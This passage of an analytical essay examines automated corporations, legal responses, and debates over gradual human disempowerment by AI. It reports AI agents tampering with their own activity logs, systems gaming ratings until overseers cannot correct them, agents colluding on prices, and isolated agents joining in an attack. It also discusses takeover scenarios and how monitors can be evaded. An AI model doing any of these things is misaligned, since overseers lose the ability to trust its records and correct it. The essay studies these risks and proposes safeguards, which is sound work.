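Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, may soon go further. Its draft law would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as manager and no need for directors, executives or employees. The law firm Fasken describes the plan in *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). A person or another company, called a member, would provide each AIC's capital. The AIC would have to stay within limits written into its software, keep a detailed log and tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous company. It could go into any lawful business except banking. The law would begin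 as a trial and expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. Legislators are due to consider the draft in January 2027.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a recognised legal form makes an AI system's conduct traceable and gives its victims somebody to sue. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the anonymous ride-hailing program in Alexander's essay. But victims can usually recover only what the company has. If an AIC with $1 million causes $50 million of damage, they have to share the $1 million unless they can show that the member left it short of capital or used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law. Software also has no job, reputation or freedom to lose, unlike a human director. Fasken is also concerned about the logs, because recent reports describe AI agents tampering with records of their own activity.

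An AIC's profits would still belong to its member, so the proposal doesn't by itself create wealth that nobody owns. Such wealth could arise if the final law let AICs own one another without requiring the chain of owners to end in a person.

Competition between governments is part of the motive. Fasken reports that company registrations bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. The Secretary of State has said that income from AICs is one reason for the plan. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced "non-human corporations" in June 2026, saying "We are open for business". According to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*, he first described these companies as paying low taxes, operating without regulation and needing no human shareholders.

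The bill that followed was much more cautious. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains that each automated company would need a human administrator to supervise it and would be liable for damage its software caused. Members of decentralised organisations would have to identify themselves. Governments evidently compete for AI companies, as Critch expected, but in this case lawyers restored most of the safeguards that the announcement had dropped.

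### Laws against AI ownership

Other legislatures are moving in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four states that have barred AI systems from being legal persons: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. In March 2026, Oklahoma's lower house passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

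A ban on personhood alone wouldn't stop Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the AI system only directs it. Some newer bills would do more. One before the Ohio General Assembly would also stop AI systems from serving as company officers or directors, and a Missouri bill would bar them from owning property (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Even these bills could be easy to get round. A company could appoint a human director who signs whatever the software recommends. American courts also usually let the state where a company is registered decide who may run it, so a firm that couldn't have an AI manager in Missouri might register in Delaware.

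A national government could end that contest between states, but US federal officials have sent mixed signals. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that an executive order of December 2025 called for states to stop regulating AI. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has demanded safety assessments of Delaware's plan and warned of possible federal legislation. He fears that AICs would shield powerful companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

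### Depending on what one wants to stop

A government with clear legal authority to shut down automated companies could still find a shutdown too harmful. Suppose a country stores 60 days' worth of food and would need a year to get human-run farms working again. If automated companies supply 10% of its food, the store can fill the gap for 600 days. If they supply 90%, it lasts 67 days. The country could shut them down without running out of food only while their share is below 60 ÷ 365, or about 16%. Rationing would raise that limit and a bad harvest would lower it, but in either case the country could pass it without people noticing any change in the shops.

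A government could also lose the power to refuse AI companies' demands. Carvalho suggests that a few dominant companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a government's access to AI systems it relied on. The threat of a cutoff might be enough to make the government comply.

Shutting down one company could also stop many others. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems as *tightly coupled* if each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack to absorb a failure. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, while a university isn't, since a cancelled lecture has no effect on the one next door. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems both tightly coupled and too complex for their operators to follow. Others have pointed out that air traffic control fits his description and has a good safety record,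 though thousands of trained people work to keep it safe.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch adds that tight coupling tends to lead to more tight coupling. A factory that keeps no spare parts has to stop when a delivery is late. It could start storing parts again, but software that finds another supplier within minutes may be cheaper. The factory then depends on the software and on suppliers who can respond that fast. Every such fix makes it harder to remove one company without disturbing the rest.

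A government could intervene in an automated company without shutting it down. When an American bank fails, regulators often take it over on a Friday and reopen it under new ownership on Monday, and customers barely notice. A government could similarly replace the owners of an automated food company, or the instructions its software follows, and leave the machines running. This would work only if the software followed its new instructions, but Critch's choice between civil war and doing nothing leaves out the option entirely.

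### Cheap goods and antitrust law

Antitrust law, the usual means of breaking up powerful companies, might not help. American courts generally apply the *consumer welfare standard*, under which a merger or business practice is illegal if it leaves consumers worse off, typically through higher prices, lower quality or reduced output. The production web sells people better goods at lower prices every year, so even a prosecutor who was certain that it was taking over the country might be unable to show that it had harmed consumers.

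The standard is also badly suited to the slower losses described earlier. In the land example, richer buyers outbid people, but no company has fixed the price. People also lose influence as workers, owners and voters, but the standard covers only their interests as consumers.

Critch goes too far when he suggests that cheap goods would make it difficult or impossible to hold the companies legally liable for harm. If a factory poisons someone's drinking water, that person can sue without mentioning prices, and prosecutors don't need to show higher prices to convict a company of bribery or tax evasion. Legislators can also replace the consumer welfare standard, which American courts adopted only in the late twentieth century. But cheap goods are an obstacle for a government that wants to break up companies only because they are too powerful.

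### What governments did in 2026

Governments still had power over AI companies in late 2026, though how firmly they used it varied widely. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The auditors could help the government see what the companies are doing. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that found the auditors inconvenient could stop cooperating. The accord shows that the government could get the leading developers to agree to terms, but it gives little indication of whether the government could make them act against their own interests.

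The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, which companies can adapt for many tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it leverage over thousands of automated firms at once, because most of them would rent their models from a few developers. But the rules apply to the models, so a steel company and a robot company could still form a closed loop using models that met every requirement. Withdrawing a model would also become harder once power stations and food suppliers depended on it.

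Texas used a more physical kind of power when it paused grid approvals for data centres. A digital company can quickly move its registration from Delaware to Nevada, but its computers still need electricity from somewhere. Texas imposed the pause while competing for other states' companies, whereas in Critch's story governments loosen their rules to attract business. The pause was relatively easy to impose because nobody yet relied on data centres that were still waiting for a connection. It doesn't switch off those already on the grid, which people may rely on.

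## Whether AI systems that obey their owners would prevent it

Governments would have less to do if the AI systems running the companies warned their owners in time. Paul Christiano raised this objection in 2021, in the discussion of Critch's post about the production web. He argued that the story would end differently if every company in it were run by an *intent-aligned* AI system, meaning one that tries to do what its user or owner wants.

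### What an obedient chief executive would do

Christiano asked what an obedient AI chief executive would decide at each point in the story. When the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it, he asked why the software wouldn't explain it to them. Later in the story, farmland and oxygen run short while new factories still get everything they need. A system that can secure electricity for a factory could put the same effort into securing food for the factory's owners.

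He accepted that competition would make companies automate and invest as efficiently as possible. An obedient company would do that too, but it would still pay out the proceeds when its owners asked for them. If the companies never pay out, somebody must have given control to software that pursues production for its own sake. The problem would then be a failure of intent alignment inside each company, and the remedy would be to build systems that do what their owners want.

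Christiano also thought that people could spend some of their wealth without falling far behind. He estimated that if a person saves 95% of her income when the average is 99%, her share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of earnings reinvested, the fall is nearer a third.) The ownerless fund that caught up with everyone else in 148 years had a much larger advantage, because people in that example spent half of their earnings. A very rich economy could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny fraction of its output.

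Another participant pointed out, however, that a company can raise its share price in ways that harm its shareholders, such as poisoning a river they drink from or ruining a rival whose shares they also own. An AI system told to maximise the share price might do both. Christiano had in mind a system that serves the shareholders themselves, which is harder to specify and isn't what the stock market rewards.

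### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A system might be 99.99% aligned, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning about long chains of decisions, but it assumes that errors multiply and nobody corrects them. In the chain of a hundred companies, a correction every ten layers was enough to keep the mine useful.

In Critch's main argument, a company's AI chief executive at first meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every other board does the same while wishing that its rivals would stop. Critch calls this a bargaining failure. He expects technology companies to pay for research on obedient AI in any case, so he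 thinks an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can reach agreements.

Christiano disputed that such software is obedient. He considered it a central example of misalignment if software behaves well only when someone can check, or pleases the board with each decision while drifting away from what the directors really want. He also doubted that companies would pay for enough research to prevent this, because software that pleases the board and passes every audit would sell well.

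Much of this disagreement depends on what the meetings involve. One reader suggested that if a few people could correct the software in a couple of days, it must have been only slightly misaligned, and the board really would be choosing speed. If correcting it took much of the effort that the original training did, Christiano's description would fit better. A nightly one-page summary would take the company almost no time, so competition gives boards a reason to drop only the meetings where the software has to wait for an answer.

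Critch also argued that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make a society healthier. If both sides in a lawsuit hire better lawyers, they may settle sooner or fight longer at greater expense. He wants developers to build AI systems that both serve their users and fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair to other people.

Critch was less convincing about who would cooperate with whom. He suggested that the production-minded parts of rival countries would work together better than the countries themselves could, and would eventually overwhelm those countries. Christiano asked how this would happen with American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals would lose business, so competition would favour firms that sold their methods for as much as they could get, which is also what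 their owners would want. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. However, their owners would also gain from such a deal.

### Ten honest advisers and a lake

Obedient systems can still produce a result that all their owners dislike. In an invented example, ten companies fish in a lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each season grow in total weight by a quarter before the next, up to the limit of 1,000 tonnes. Each company can catch up to 100 tonnes a season and earns $1,000 a tonne. Its owner can earn 20% a year on other investments, so $1.20 next year is worth $1 to her now.

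If each company catches 20 tonnes, 800 tonnes remain and grow back to 1,000. Each owner then earns $20,000 every season forever, which is worth

20,000 + 20,000 ÷ 0.20 = $120,000

to her today. If every company catches 100 tonnes, the lake is empty after one season and each owner has made $100,000.

Each owner asks her AI adviser what to do. The table gives the value of each choice in today's money.

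| Her company's catch | Others catch 20 tonnes until somebody catches more | Others catch 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | $120,000 | about $28,000 |
| 100 tonnes | $175,000 | $100,000 |

The $175,000 comes from catching 100 tonnes now and 90 next season, when the other owners have seen what she did and all ten companies empty the lake. The $28,000 comes from catching 20 tonnes now and a tenth of the few fish left next season.

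Each owner makes more money by catching 100 tonnes, whatever the others do, and an honest adviser has to tell her so. It also tells her that the lake will soon be empty and that all ten owners would be better off if they all caught less. The owners believe their advisers and empty the lake. Each makes $100,000 instead of $120,000, although no adviser lied, made a mistake or disobeyed. An adviser that secretly kept the catch down to protect the lake would be disobeying its owner.

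### What a binding agreement changes

Suppose the ten owners can sign a contract that limits each company to 20 tonnes and fines it for every extra tonne. If inspectors always notice cheating, any fine above $1,000 a tonne makes it unprofitable. If they notice only half the time, the fine must exceed $2,000. With a large enough fine, the advisers recommend 20 tonnes, though they are just as obedient as before.

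The contract also needs a rule for owners who refuse to sign. If nine companies bind themselves and the tenth doesn't, the tenth can catch 100 tonnes a season for five years, which is worth more than $350,000 to its owner. The other nine owners get less than $80,000 each, so they would have done better without a contract. The owners can avoid this by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. Each owner then chooses between $120,000 if she signs and $100,000 if she doesn't.

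Obedient advisers could help by thinking of that clause and explaining it to their owners. One participant in the 2021 discussion asked why Critch's AI chief executives wouldn't propose similar deals to one another. Another argued that if people first built obedient systems, those systems could work out better ways to cooperate. Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but the second participant's argument makes it less urgent to solve the bargaining problem before building such systems.

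The rate of return also changes the result. If the owners can earn only 10% elsewhere, restraint is worth $220,000 to each of them and abandoning it is worth about $182,000. The threat that everyone else will also abandon restraint is then enough to protect the lake without a contract. This works at any return below 12.5%. Between 12.5% and 25%, the owners need an enforced contract.

If other investments return more than 25% a year, even a single owner of the whole lake would make more money by selling all the fish at once and investing the proceeds, since the fish grow by only 25% a year. The steel and robot companies earned 67%, so in an economy like theirs, ten companies with perfect advice and perfect contracts would still empty the lake unless the price of fish rose fast enough to reward waiting. A family that eats from the lake would need to own part of it or have legal protection.

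### Whether AI makes agreements cheap enough

The contract makes each fishing company $20,000 better off, so the owners will sign it only if negotiation, inspection and enforcement cost less than that. AI would probably make negotiation and inspection cheaper. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, competing agents agreed on common prices by email, though at their customers' expense. Enforcement still needs a court or some other power that all the parties fear. Critch pointed out that antitrust law can also hinder such bargains.

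The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would enforce limits on competition. The leading powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If honest AI advisers warned them that uncontrolled competition would kill them, he expected them to stop it. He also thought they were few enough to bargain and strong enough to bear the burden. This would no longer be true if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers first.

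Shulman compared the situation to nuclear deterrence rather than climate change. Nuclear war would kill the leaders themselves within hours, and they have avoided it so far. Climate change does its damage slowly, mostly to other people, and decades of honest scientific advice haven't produced enough action. If an ascended economy arrived through falling incomes and rising land prices, it would look more like climate change until quite late. His argument therefore gives a much stronger reason to doubt human extinction than to doubt a gradual loss of influence.

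An AI system's honest advice can also be wrong. One participant imagined two governments whose military AI systems honestly recommend hair-trigger threats and then fight until both sides are ruined. Shulman doubted that anyone would give irreversible control to systems so bad at forecasting. But a government might trust a system in war because it had been excellent at everything else.

Everybody also has conflicting wishes, a condition the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group calls being *self-unaligned*. Suppose a fishing-company owner wants the lake to survive and a new house this year. Her adviser can make either wish feel more important by choosing which consequences to describe first. If she buys the house and later regrets it, her regret doesn't prove that the adviser disobeyed her. The group adds that an AI system might try to make its user's wishes more consistent so that she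 is easier to serve, and considers this potentially dangerous.

### When the systems only seem to obey

Christiano gave his own version of the scenario in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Companies and governments train AI systems to produce results that people will rate highly, and at first the systems do excellent work. When one of them games its ratings, people add better sensors and audits, often with the help of more AI. This works until the systems become so good at producing favourable reports that nobody can see what is really happening, and people lose the ability to correct them.

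From the outside, this looks much like the production web. Companies automate because their rivals do, the figures look good and the boards are satisfied. But the systems in Christiano's story are aimed at high ratings, not at the good of the people who give them, which is an extreme case of "you get what you measure". Better coordination would still help, because competitors who could agree to slow down would have more time to find the fault. One reviewer who compared the stories thought that fixing either of the two failures would make both stories implausible.

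The two writers nonetheless recommend different work. Critch would reduce the competitive pressure and strengthen the institutions that oversee AI systems, while Christiano would correct the systems' aims. Christiano's story also gives a reason not to rely on constant vigilance, since the people in it are vigilant and their methods fail once the systems are skilled enough.

### Whether some AI has to seek power

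Some researchers think that badly chosen measures can't cause a permanent disaster unless an AI system also seeks power. If no system resists correction, people can change the measure once they notice the harm. YouTube, for example, first recommended videos to maximise clicks, then changed its algorithm to take account of what viewers said about the videos, without having to shut the site down.

The usual counterexample is fossil fuel, which people find hard to give up even though they know it does harm. But replacing fossil fuel means rebuilding power stations and vehicles, while an automated economy that served people badly might need only new instructions, as long as its software accepted them. Christiano agrees with the objection's main point. He regards catastrophic cases of "you get what you measure" as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, and considers the other cases missed opportunities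 rather than threats to humanity's survival.

That answer leaves out organisations. The petrol stations' pricing software sought no power, but nobody corrected it during the years studied, because the station owners were earning more. A company can use AI systems that merely carry out their assigned tasks to lobby against new rules or move to another country. The harm lasts only if something resists correction, but that could be a group of people with a profitable business.

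### One powerful system or many services

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, thinks this discussion concerns the wrong problem. In a comment on the Prague group's announcement, he called the problem between developers and one AI harder and more lethal than any other. He argued that people turn to problems that look easier because nobody has a workable plan for this one.

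The group answered that AI will probably improve continuously, without a sudden jump. The most powerful system would then remain weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. Politics and the economy would also have changed a great deal before the most dangerous systems arrived. If Yudkowsky is right, an ascended economy may never have time to form, which is what Alexander expected. Christiano's objection to Critch would also rest on a false premise, because nobody would know how to build the obedient chief executive it assumes.

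Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares doubts that Drexler's services would solve the problem. He argues that if developers divide a powerful AI into services, either the services are too limited to matter or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the original problem. A defender of Drexler's approach replied that it doesn't assume limited intelligence, but relies on the claim that collusion between very capable systems is fragile and that developers can set up conditions that make it fail. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely too heavily on such safeguards, since OpenAI had meant to keep its 1,200 agents isolated.

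Critics also say that AI has not developed as Drexler expected. In a 2023 debate, one of them observed that a few laboratories had each built a single general model, rather than the field producing thousands of specialised components. Copies of a model share the same training and upgrades, so they have little reason to form rival factions. The other side replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service that answered a request and stopped. A human assistant can also be good at many things, yet companies still divide work among specialists.

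Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI supervisor had different jobs but were lenient in the same ways, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly identical. Yet Andon Labs uses separate agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries. In the Beer Game, the very small Qwen-3 4B kept costs lower than GPT-5 mini, so a company may not need the most capable model for a narrow job. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a menu of models with GPT-5, a single product that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower, more careful one.

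Drexler seems to have correctly predicted how companies would divide the work, but not how developers would build the systems that do it. This could make agreements between companies both easier to reach and more dangerous. Ten fishing companies advised by copies of one model might quickly agree on a quota, but ten petrol stations advised the same way might agree just as quickly on a high price.

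### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

New participants resumed the debate between Christiano and Critch after Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The paper argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to keep humans in control. In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that the convincing versions of this threat either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power.

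The critic expects humans to keep most of the income, as owners of capital. Even if AI systems earn wages, they face the same competition that threatens human workers. Companies can make more copies until the pay barely covers the cost of running them, and governments can tax the rest. This competition wouldn't hold down the income of an AI system that owned capital, but the critic sees no competitive reason for people to let one own any, since an owner can give software complete freedom to make money and still keep the money.

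According to the notes, the people in charge probably would not lose control either. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. Honest AI advisers would tell them what was coming, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement. Threats alone would be enough to maintain cooperation, as they were for the fishing companies at a 10% return. The notes give everyone losing power despite aligned AI about a tenth of the likelihood of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

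One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people can lose real power while keeping formal power. British governments act in the name of the King, who decides very little. An AI system that works for a ministry or a company might similarly serve the institution's interests rather than those of the person formally in charge. The comparison is good, but British monarchs lost their power to other people with armies, money and votes. It also doesn't explain how an obedient system would come to put the institution's interests ahead of those of its head.

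Another reply is that owners may trade safety for speed even when their AI systems are honest with them. An AI system might tell its owner that it can build a successor, but with only a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. The owner might accept if rivals were accepting such offers. After ten successive upgrades at those odds, the chance that every successor had turned out aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so aligned AI may not stay aligned if owners keep making this trade. According to the notes, the opposite could also happen, with fairly well-aligned systems spending years improving alignment and each generation being better than the last.

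One co-author remarked that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. A different critic replied that people who don't understand companies still buy shares and receive the profits. This critic asked for one plausible story in which no human ends up rich, including an explanation of why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods.

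*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario that depends on AI being somewhat misaligned. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. They let the systems spend some resources on projects of no value to anyone, and they adopt beliefs that justify this. People who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. No system has to seize power, and the customers get roughly what they ask for.

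The critic thinks most work on the problem can wait, because the problem would develop slowly and better AI could help solve it. This argument is reasonable for problems people can still reverse when they notice them. It is less persuasive for the ownership of AI companies, since citizens who no longer work or pay taxes would have less power to demand a share.

### Protection by trade and property law

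The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic for a different reason. Responding to a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he expects "checks and balances forever". He argues that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to combine against people, and that individuals have long lived safely among groups that could crush them if everyone cooperated. One reviewer objected that the paper's argument doesn't depend on AI systems colluding, and that rivalry among humans has done little to protect monkeys.

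*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses legal rights for AI systems, including rights to own property, sign contracts and bring claims in court. Supporters of such proposals hope that a system that can earn what it wants lawfully will have less reason to take it by force. It would also have a reason to defend the property law that protects everyone else, because that law would protect its own assets too.

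Property law protects people from theft but not from being outbid. One of Kulveit's co-authors compares humanity to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city and have honest human representatives. Companies keep offering more for the land and governments keep taxing it, until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they run out of money paying rent. Their mistake is to sell, since in the earlier land example, people who kept the land and leased most of it had an income for as long as they owned it. A tax those owners couldn't pay would be a greater danger to them than a high offer, which they could refuse.

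The two groups of optimists also disagree with each other. The critics' argument about income is strongest if AI systems own nothing, while the proposal for AI rights would let them own property. An AI system with property and no human beneficiary could become the fund that never has to pay anybody. When asked which protection would fail first, one of Kulveit's co-authors named the absence of strong AI rights.

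AI systems that did exactly what their owners asked would also do little for people who own no capital. In the earlier example, ninety such people lost a combined income of 54 when AI took over all the work. In 2019, the typical American household spent about 3% of its budget on charity and voluntary gifts. If the ten owners gave away 3% of their combined income of 100, the ninety would receive 3 in total. The economy would have to grow to eighteen times its size before gifts at that rate replaced the lost income.

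### What researchers expect

In their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked specialists in AI safety and governance how AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it caused one. Among the 75 who replied, Christiano's "you get what you measure" ranked narrowly ahead of scenarios such as takeover by a single superintelligence. One researcher discounted this lead because the scenario's close resemblance to ordinary life may make it seem more plausible than it is.

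The 2021 survey is dated because its respondents had not yet seen ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. More than half thought that greater inequality from AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. But they rated each scenario separately, so the results don't update the 2021 ranking.

Individual estimates differ widely. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant put the chance of something like the paper's scenario at about 40%, but included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. The critic who called total disempowerment ten times less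 likely did not count those outcomes as part of it, so the two may disagree less about the future than they appear to.

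## Ways to keep an automated economy answerable to people

People who disagree about how likely an ascended economy is can still agree to watch for one, because watching imposes little burden. Stronger precautions, such as new taxes or limits on what AI agents may do, impose more and can themselves go wrong.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. They suggest similar indicators for culture and politics, such as how much of what people read comes from AI. Existing data cover only some of what would be useful to know.

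| Indicator | Can anyone compute it now? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, from national accounts | Income from shares and benefits |
| Household spending as a share of GDP | Yes, from national accounts | How unequally households share it |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Yes, in most rich countries | Power that people have as voters |
| Share of company wealth that belongs to people | Partly, from tax records and share registers | Owners behind long chains of funds |
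| Share of business decisions that AI makes alone | No | Managers who approve everything |
| Money that AI agents spend without approval | No | What the money is for |

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) gathers public statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, electricity for computing and movement between jobs. These figures measure how much AI an economy uses, not how much influence people have lost. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who let AI write all their code may be more powerful than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and cannot realistically regain it.

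*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, measures influence by which groups can settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, any of the ten possible groups of three can do so. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those ten groups is entirely human. If they take three, the AI members can decide everything without a human vote.

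Software can also gain influence without a seat on a board. If it chooses which three plans reach an all-human board, people still cast every vote, but they cannot choose a plan that the software left out. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as infrastructure and defence, and tests of whether an organisation could return decisions to people.

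A company can cheaply check whether its human supervisors are paying attention. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending them decisions they should reject. If a manager approves all 20 bad purchases planted among her usual ones, her employer can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 14% of such purchases. One reader replied that the test misses supervisors who notice a fault but keep quiet because they fear liability.

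Closed loops are harder to detect. A statistician could use Binder's tables to trace how much of the steel industry's output eventually reaches households, but a loop of a few firms wouldn't be visible in totals for whole industries. She would also need ownership records, because she couldn't tell a closed loop from companies whose owner is saving for retirement using production figures alone.

### A separate economy for AI agents

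*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes limiting how quickly trouble among AI agents can reach everyone else. It describes a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. The *permeability* of a sandbox economy is how much events inside it affect events outside. According to the paper, a very permeable sandbox economy is likely to emerge by accident unless someone designs a different kind.

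Agents in a completely sealed sandbox would be useless because they couldn't deal with people or ordinary businesses. One option is to give agents their own currency for paying one another, and have a supervised exchange convert it into dollars. If prices among the agents collapsed, the exchange could slow conversions while people found out why, as a circuit breaker does on a stock market.

This would protect people less if they kept their savings in the agents' currency or lent against it, because a fall in its value would make them poorer however slow the exchange was. The separation also depends on what all firms do. No single company can create it, because a firm that connects its agents directly to customers takes business from firms that don't.

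A separate currency could also make a closed loop easier to form, because the steel and robot companies could pay each other in it without needing dollars. A government could prevent this by requiring agents to use ordinary money to pay taxes or to buy something essential, such as land or electricity. They could earn that money only by selling to the outside economy.

Nobody has tried such an economy at scale. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which agents bid against each other with a self-contained currency and got good results, as long as they could plan ahead. The fixed budgets that cut costs in the Beer Game are further evidence that simple limits can help, though those agents shared a goal.

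### Identity, deposits and limits

Most of the same researchers proposed more detailed rules in a second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They worry that a group of specialised agents could together do everything a person can, although none could alone. The paper proposes combining market rules, safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring and outside regulation, so that one layer catches what another misses. However, the layers could fail together if AI systems share the same mistakes.

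Every agent would have an unforgeable digital identity linked to its legal owner. Any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. A victim could then find somebody to sue even if the agent that caused the harm no longer existed.

Agents would also put down a deposit before taking on risky work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had been malicious or negligent. Like the fines for overfishing the lake, the deposit has to be larger the more misconduct the overseer misses. Large deposits would favour rich companies over small ones, and a company that could persuade the overseer to clear it would keep its deposit, however large.

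Fees could make agents pay for externalities. Under one proposal, agents adding to a shared database would pay a lot for text that was 95% redundant and little for something new, because near-copies of existing entries make the database less useful. A tiny tax on every message between agents could similarly discourage them from making thousands of pointless offers, though it would also fall on useful messages.

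Other limits would apply automatically when a group of agents acquired computing power or created new agents unusually fast. Monitors might quarantine the group or ration its resources. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the thresholds secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them.

They would have people approve actions with effects outside the sandbox, but expect this to become impractical at high volumes. If a thousand agents each made 100 purchases an hour, and each purchase took a minute to approve, the work would require about 1,700 people. They also acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

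Any test of these rules would need agents that try to get round them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine booking agents that reserve more tables than their users need. Restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Each system does well by its own measure, and testing the booking agents against restaurants that never changed their behaviour wouldn't have revealed the problem.

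Requiring insurance would give insurers a financial reason to look for such problems. If a company needs insurance before its agents can trade, an insurer that expects them to cause expensive accidents will charge more or refuse to cover them. Insurance suits harms that lead to a claim, such as a fraudulent payment, but people who gradually lose influence over an economy have no obvious claim to file. A very large disaster could also bankrupt the insurer.

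### Private inspectors with public licences

Insurers and auditors could also do some of a government's work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the results.

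Companies may hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A government therefore has to check the regulators' results itself, which requires some of the expertise it hoped they would provide.

California adopted part of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved inspectors called independent verification organisations, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their judgement. Companies do not have to hire an auditor, as they would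 under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, but they have an incentive to do so because an audit can reduce their legal liability.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to move some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing inspectors inside leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is for investigators to be independent of AI companies. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, published by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator who depends on such gifts can examine only what the company is willing to support, though this doesn't show that METR's conclusions were wrong. A levy on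 all AI developers could fund investigations without letting any one developer choose which to support.

### What a tax has to achieve

Inspectors can make companies behave better, but they don't change who owns them. If funds that never pay out to anyone keep growing faster than people's savings, the funds could still end up owning the economy, even if companies behave well.

In the example where everyone earned 10% a year and people spent half of it, the fund grew at 10% and people's wealth at 5%. A tax on the fund alone would have to take at least half of the fund's returns to keep it from growing faster than people's wealth. In general, the tax rate has to be at least the fraction of earnings that people spend.

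If the government taxed everyone's returns and paid the revenue to people, they would still have an income even if ownerless funds came to own everything. A 30% tax would give them 30% of all the income. In the land example, the same tax would let them keep 72% of the land.

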